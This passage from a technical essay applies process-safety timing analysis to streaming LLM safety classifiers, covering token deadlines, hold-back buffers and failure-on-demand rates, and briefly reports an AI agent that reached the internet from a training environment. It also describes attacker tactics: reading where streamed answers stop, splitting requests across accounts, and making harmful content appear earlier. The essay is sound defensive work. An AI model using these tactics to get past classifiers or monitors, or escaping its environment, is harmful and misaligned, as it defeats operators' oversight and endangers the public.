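For a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 66 attempts at 0.1 bits of information per attempt, and 33 at 0.2 bits. This cannot be a strict minimum, although the paper presents it as one, because a single reply that fully reveals a yes-or-no fact makes further attempts unnecessary. But across seven models, attackers who adapted to the replies needed about half as many attempts when the information per attempt doubled. They needed roughly a thousand attempts when they saw only the answers, and a few dozen when they also saw the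 model's reasoning.

A plain refusal or acceptance carries at most one bit. The point where a streamed answer is cut off can carry more, because the words just before it are probably close to what triggered the flag. If a 200-token answer were equally likely to stop at any token, the position would carry log2(200), or 7.6 bits. If the system releases text in blocks of 32 tokens, there are only seven possible positions, and the maximum falls to 2.8 bits. A hold-back buffer therefore has a second benefit, because it can prevent the user from seeing the passage that caused the stop.

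Explaining why a safeguard stopped something can help an attacker. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards that block an AI agent's actions while an attacker reads every message. Attacks succeeded 30.3 percent of the time when the safeguard gave no explanation and 39.3 percent when its explanations followed hand-written rules. Messages that the team had refined against a simulated attacker lowered the rate to 31.1 percent and let more legitimate tasks finish. Operators can therefore give honest users a useful explanation, but should test the wording against people who want to misuse it.

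Even when a system stops an answer without explanation, the asker can learn from whether the attempt worked. In simulations by Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, attackers who learned only from which requests passed succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for those who never changed their approach.

### Deadlines for accounts

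Operators can respond to repeated attempts by limiting use, suspending accounts or having a person review them. These measures also have a deadline, which is when the asker has collected enough pieces. If half of the ten-piece secret counts as critical disclosure, the operator has to act before about the seventh stopped answer. At one attempt a minute, a human reviewer has only a few minutes. If the service locks an account for the rest of the day after two stopped answers, the seventh comes on the fourth day, which gives the reviewer time to read the conversations.

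Automatic suspension after three stopped answers would leave the reader with 27 percent of the secret on average. But someone with four accounts gets 12 answers and 72 percent of it, so how well suspension works depends on how hard it is to open another account.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an evaluation that measures how much time safeguards add to an attacker's project. When testers attacking the system would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks. The developer doesn't ban the testers because constant bans would leave them little time for testing. Suppose a project needs 40 answers and an attacker can get two a day from an unguarded model, so the project takes 20 days. If the safeguards add 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days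 to reach the same chance of success. The protection then comes from people giving up before day 50.

The same paper compares a response time with a deadline for the service as a whole. In a simulation, a method that defeats all the safeguards suddenly becomes available, and the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level. A developer who can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. Both figures are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues say a month would be too slow if the method let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

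Anthropic gives more concrete response times for its own safeguards. The last column below sets them, and the measures for single accounts, against the deadline that applies:

| Measure | Time it takes | What it has to come before |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | Seconds after the last permitted stop | The answer that completes the secret |
| Review by a person | Depends on staffing | The same answer, at the fastest pace the limits allow |
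| Retraining the classifier on a new attack | 30–40 minutes to build, 1–2 hours to test, sometimes days to install | Enough successful answers for users who have learned the attack |
| Other adjustments to the classifiers | 1–10 days | The same |
| A new kind of defence | Weeks to months | The end of a long project |

Retraining can make attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from past attacks. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate on the later half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

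These times suit the threat Anthropic considers most likely, in which a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic expects highly effective public ways to defeat the safeguards to be available on at most one day in five to ten. But dozens of answers can fit into one such day, and the novice could carry out the plan later without the model. Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty and says its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. Any measure that waits for repeated attempts is too late to protect a secret like the door code, which a single answer can give away.

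Reviewing one account at a time also misses a person who spreads requests across several. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model. They tested it on computer attacks that AI agents had divided among accounts and that were mixed with 100 times as many harmless conversations. It caught 85.0 percent of the attacks, with a detection time of 25.4 harmful steps. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 68.3 percent, with a detection time of 37.2 harmful steps.

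Twenty-five steps is about halfway through a 50-step process, but far too late for a secret that is half known after seven answers. The monitor also refused at least once in 4.3 percent of harmless conversations, and its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Sun and colleagues argue that no monitor of this kind can hold back persistent attackers without greatly burdening honest users if both keep arriving through new accounts that the service cannot link. In that case, the operator needs other evidence, such as verified identities, or must make new accounts expensive.

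## Counting a streaming classifier as a layer of protection

Before an engineer can count a safety instrumented function (SIF) in a risk calculation, its sensor, logic solver and valve together have to finish within the time that the process allows. The same condition for streamed text is

detection delay + delivery delay − hold-back < token deadline

In the symbols of the earlier delivery formula, with L for the token deadline, this becomes

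d + b + r × (t1 + t2) − H < L

The left side is the number of tokens that reach the reader from harm onset onward, including the onset token. In the earlier example without a buffer, it is 20 + 32 + 80 × 0.25 = 72 tokens. This is below the bakery recipe's deadline of 80 tokens, so the stop is in time.

Other answers turn harmful faster or slower than the recipe, and server response times vary by hour. The operator therefore has to state how often the condition must hold, such as for 99 percent of the harmful answers that the classifier detects.

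### When the averages look fine

Nuclear engineers have the same problem when the safeguard is a person. A control-room operator may misunderstand an alarm, or understand it and act too late. Suh (2021) describes a method that adds the probabilities of these two failures. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, funded research on estimating the probability that a task takes longer than the time available. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) combines the full ranges of time required and time available, because comparing only the averages can miss cases where the operator acts too late.

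For example, a hypothetical chatbot's servers are quiet 80 percent of the time and busy the rest. The chatbot releases 60 tokens before a stop takes effect when the servers are quiet, and 90 when they are busy.

| Token deadline | Share of harmful answers | Quiet servers, 60 tokens out | Busy servers, 90 tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | Late | Late |
| 80 | 30% | In time | Late |
| 200 | 60% | In time | In time |

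The share of late stops is 10% + 30% × 20% = 16%. But the average response is 66 tokens and the average deadline is 148 tokens, so the chatbot would pass the 50 percent rule if its operator compared only the averages.

The calculation assumes that busy hours affect all kinds of answers equally. If they coincided with answers that have an 80-token deadline, 30 percent of the stops would be late. An attacker who always asks for the quantities first could give every answer a 40-token deadline, and then every stop would be late.

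### Adding misses and late stops

A demand on the classifier is an attempt that would end in the harm if there were no classifier. The classifier can fail by missing the harmful answer or by flagging it too late. No single answer can fail in both ways, so the probabilities add up:

PFD = P(missed) + P(detected but late)

In the truncation test that Sharma and colleagues ran in 2025, the system failed to block 3.30 percent of attempts and stopped another 1.17 percent late. If late stops count as failures, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 4.47 percent. Engineers often quote the inverse of the PFD, the risk reduction factor, which is about 22 here, or about 30 if only the misses count.

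Late stops also limit what better detection can achieve. If the classifiers had missed nothing, the late stops alone would have kept the PFD at 1.17 percent and the risk reduction factor at about 85. Safety integrity level 2 requires a PFD below 1 percent, so by this arithmetic the system could not reach that level without faster stops.

These numbers illustrate the method but are far from a figure that a plant could use. Sharma and colleagues assembled the attacks from published techniques, their own discoveries and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms within set limits, which probably makes the result on similar attacks look too good. Although the sample of ten thousand answers is large, the attacks were all aimed at just ten questions about chemical weapons.

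Some of the 330 unblocked answers were probably harmless, too. The team had discarded prompts that got no harmful answer from a model without refusal training, but the guarded model has that training and may have refused some of the remaining prompts. Counting only harmful answers would lower the number of failures, but it would also lower the number of real demands, because some of the blocked attempts would not have produced a harmful answer either. The true factor could therefore be higher or lower than 22.

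The same probability of failure on demand (PFD) produces more frequent failures in a service that faces demands every day than in a vessel's safety instrumented function (SIF), which may go years without one. At a PFD of 4.47 percent, a chatbot that receives 100 harmful requests a day would let through four or five of them. The failures are also spread unevenly across users, because someone who finds a prompt that works will use it again, and for that person the PFD is close to 1.

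### What the classifier adds to other layers

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes its safeguards as a "swiss-cheese" model, in which one layer covers the holes in another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes this kind of reasoning because "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It multiplies the layers' miss rates, as plant analysts do, provided the layers fail independently.

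Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added to Anthropic's prototype by replaying a sample of prompts from their attack programme against four versions of the system. Attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against one with ordinary refusal training. Adding a prompt classifier lowered the rate to 2 percent, and adding an answer classifier as well lowered it to 0.5 percent. The prompt classifier therefore reduced the risk sevenfold and the answer classifier another fourfold, but the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

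The fourfold figure is much lower than the factor of 22 from the truncation test, but the factor of 22 is for both classifiers together, in a later system and against different attacks. An analyst who credited the answer classifier with a factor of 22 and then credited the prompt classifier separately would count the prompt classifier twice.

Cunningham and colleagues later built a cascade in which the first stage is a probe on the guarded model's own activations. This resembles the tank whose control system and SIF shared one level sensor. A prompt that changes the activations might both make the model comply and lower the probe's score. Since the second stage receives only what the probe escalates, the two stages count as one layer in a risk calculation.

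### Prevention, mitigation and partial credit

As with the late valve, whether a stop counts as prevention or mitigation depends on which event is being assessed. Suppose that a classifier always stops the recipe after the spices but before the quantities. It is a preventive layer for the event "a rival can bake the biscuits", but it only limits the damage for the event "a rival learns any secret". An operator who cares about both events needs two calculations with two deadlines, and the classifier can get full credit in one and none in the other.

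Where harm grows with the amount of text, the operator can give partial credit instead. Clymer and colleagues suggest grading each answer from 0, not helpful at all, to 1, as helpful to the attacker as an answer from the model without safeguards. The share of the harm that remains is then

P(missed) × 1 + P(late) × v + P(in time) × u

where v is the average grade of a late fragment and u the average grade of a fragment that was stopped in time. If late fragments are worth half an answer and timely ones nothing, the 2025 test gives 3.30 + 0.59 = 3.89 percent, and the risk reduction factor rises from 22 to about 26.

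But a timely stop may also release a fragment of the answer. If these fragments have an average grade of only 0.01, they add almost a full percentage point, because there are so many of them, and the factor drops to about 21. Partial credit can therefore lower the score as well as raise it, so an operator who claims it for late stops should also grade the timely ones. Attempts that the prompt classifier blocks get a grade of exactly zero.

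This kind of average doesn't suit the door code example. A system that leaks the whole code once in 100 attempts and one that leaks a single digit every fifth attempt could have similar averages, but only the first could let someone in after a single attempt.

### Where the comparison with a plant holds

A SIF and a streaming classifier both measure, decide and then act. Their designers can make the same mistake of crediting the measurement without checking how long the action takes. Other AI safeguards show this mistake too. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports how long an agent kept running after it reached the internet from a training environment.

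The comparison is weaker for the deadline, because the bakery has to decide how many facts make up the harm, while the time at which the vessel bursts is set by physics. Engineers make similar choices when they define the hazardous event they are timing, or assume a walking speed for the person who approaches the robot. Unlike the vessel's bursting time, though, a token deadline can get shorter after a software update, because a new chatbot model may put the quantities first. The operator therefore has to measure the deadline again for each new model and report it with the date and the model's name.

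Unlike a stuck valve, attackers also study the system meant to stop them. Sharma and colleagues observed that attackers tend to target the weakest component, which seemed to be the grading rubric in the attack programme. If timing were the weakest part of a system, attackers would presumably look for prompts that make the harmful part of the answer appear earlier.

Clymer and colleagues address this by continuing the evaluation after release. In their example, testers who are on average more capable than the novices of concern keep searching for weaknesses, and the developer pays for reported attacks and buys some on the black market. A PFD measured this way is valid for a certain period and against a certain kind of attacker. Cunningham and colleagues' results show why both should be stated. No participant in their reward programme found a single method that got the earlier cascade to answer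 all the questions in full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Harm may also have no threshold as clear as a vessel bursting, but many industrial limits are imprecise too. The old pipes at the British refinery had a design temperature of 280 degrees, but they would not have gone from sound to broken between 280 and 281. Engineers set a limit on the safe side and require the SIF to keep the process within it. An operator can do the same by setting the limit at a quarter of a full answer, as long as the operator doesn't change it after seeing the results.

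The timing condition carries over from process plants to streaming classifiers better than the probability of failure on demand (PFD) does. The condition holds if one token count is smaller than another, which can be checked from a recorded answer. The PFD depends on treating attacks as random draws from a known population, and attackers undermine this assumption when they adapt.

### A margin without ageing seals

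The 50 percent rule leaves a margin for equipment that slows with age. Software doesn't age, but its response time can increase suddenly. The table starts from the 72-token example and changes one thing at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Tokens out before the stop | Token deadline | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 80 | Yes |
| The model writes 120 tokens per second instead of 80 | 82 | 80 | No |
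| Heavy load: classifier and stop take 0.4 s instead of 0.25 s | 84 | 80 | No |
| Batches of 48 tokens instead of 32 | 88 | 80 | No |
| The classifier takes 0.74 s longer | 131 | 80 | No |
| A new model gets to the point sooner | 72 | 60 | No |
| Faster model, heavy load and larger batches together | 116 | 80 | No |

*RealGuard* (2026) tested two safety classifiers of the same size. One took 792 milliseconds per judgment and the other 57, which is the 0.74-second difference used here. Their F1 scores for spotting harmful requests were within two points of each other, so an operator who chose between them by accuracy alone could pick the slower one and not notice that the model generates almost 60 more tokens before every stop.

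The first three changes add 10, 12 and 16 tokens separately, or 38 in total. Together they add 44, because a faster model writes more tokens during each extra fraction of a second. A margin therefore has to come from the worst combination:

hold-back > worst response expected before the next test − token deadline

The operator doesn't need a margin for changes it controls, such as larger batches or a new classifier, because it can test them before customers use them. Heavy load arrives without warning, and a faster model may too if another company runs the model. With both at once, the total is 20 + 32 + 120 × 0.4 = 100 tokens, so the system needs a buffer of 21 tokens. At the normal speed, this buffer delays the text by about a quarter of a second.

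The 50 percent rule would have required a buffer of 33 tokens in the same example, regardless of which changes were possible. That is more than the unannounced changes alone require, but slightly too little if the operator also enlarges the batches without testing them first.

No reasonable buffer is long enough for a new attack that delays detection by hundreds of tokens. The stated share of cases has to account for such attacks, and only testing with new attacks can measure how common they are.

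### When to test again

An operator could use Dearden's doubling test intervals on a shorter scale. It would run a full test before every change to the model, the classifier, the batch size or the delivery software, another on the first day in service, and then more after two days, four, eight and so on up to a month. The next change would restart the sequence. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the models every 24 hours, so the sequence would never get past its first day and the test would have to run automatically.

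To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of stops are late, the operator needs about 300 independent test answers with no late stops, because 0.99^300 is just under 5 percent. For a limit of 0.1 percent, it needs about 3,000 such answers. Answers to 300 versions of the same attack would not be independent.

Part of the measurement takes almost no extra work. Every real stop, including a false alarm, shows how many tokens the service delivered after the flagged one. The service with 100,000 answers a day in the first section made about 495 stops daily, so it collected more timing data in a day than a safety instrumented function (SIF) does in its lifetime. These records can't be used to measure the detection delay, because nobody has marked where the harm began, but they would have exposed a fault that lets through 128 tokens.

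Dearden also advises comparing each test result with the time the healthy equipment took when new, allowing for expected growth, instead of with the longer limit in the specification. Suppose the 72-token system measures 78 tokens one morning although nobody has changed anything. It still meets its 80-token deadline, but something has slowed it down, and the operator should find out what before the busy hours.

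### What safety cases and frameworks state

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk stays below a stated level. In the example that Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the output classifier "immediately blocks" harmful responses, but their description of the safeguard doesn't specify how many tokens or seconds that takes. Timing could be covered by another claim in their argument, that the safeguards evaluated are a cautious stand-in for those in service. If testers faced a system that stopped answers within 20 tokens and customers got one that took 100, that claim would be false, however well the classifier scored.

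*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews companies' policies for managing severe risks. It quotes one, apparently NVIDIA's: "decreasing the speed of onset for a hazard is essential". The policy's measures include classifiers that detect and block misuse. Speed of onset is close to the idea behind process safety time, but the quoted passage gives no figure for the hazard or the classifier.

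OpenAI has published actual times for its research systems, though not for answers to customers. OpenAI's *Control Room*, named after the system it describes, gives a 35-second limit on halting a research job. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the delay occurs because the software that checks permissions uses a stored copy, which can be briefly out of date after a stopped job loses its permission to use the model. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

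The 35 seconds start only after a person or system decides to stop the job. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in that window. The final element, which here is the 35-second stop, therefore takes up about 2 percent of the response time, whereas the valve took up most of it in the vessel's slow design. Making the stop immediate would hardly shorten the total.

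OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also concerns training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. For wider risk management, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on emerging standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems.

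Microsoft's guarantee of about 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens, for Azure's faster mode is the closest thing to a response time for an output filter. Like a token deadline, it is measured from the start of the harmful content, but it is three times as long as the recipe's deadline. Other companies may have unpublished limits.

A safety case could state such a limit as follows: "In at least 99 percent of detected attacks from a named test set, fewer than 80 tokens reach the customer, counting from harm onset." Thelimit would apply at up to 120 tokens per second and under peak load, as measured on a given date. A tester can prove this claim wrong, unlike a claim that the classifier stops harmful output "immediately".
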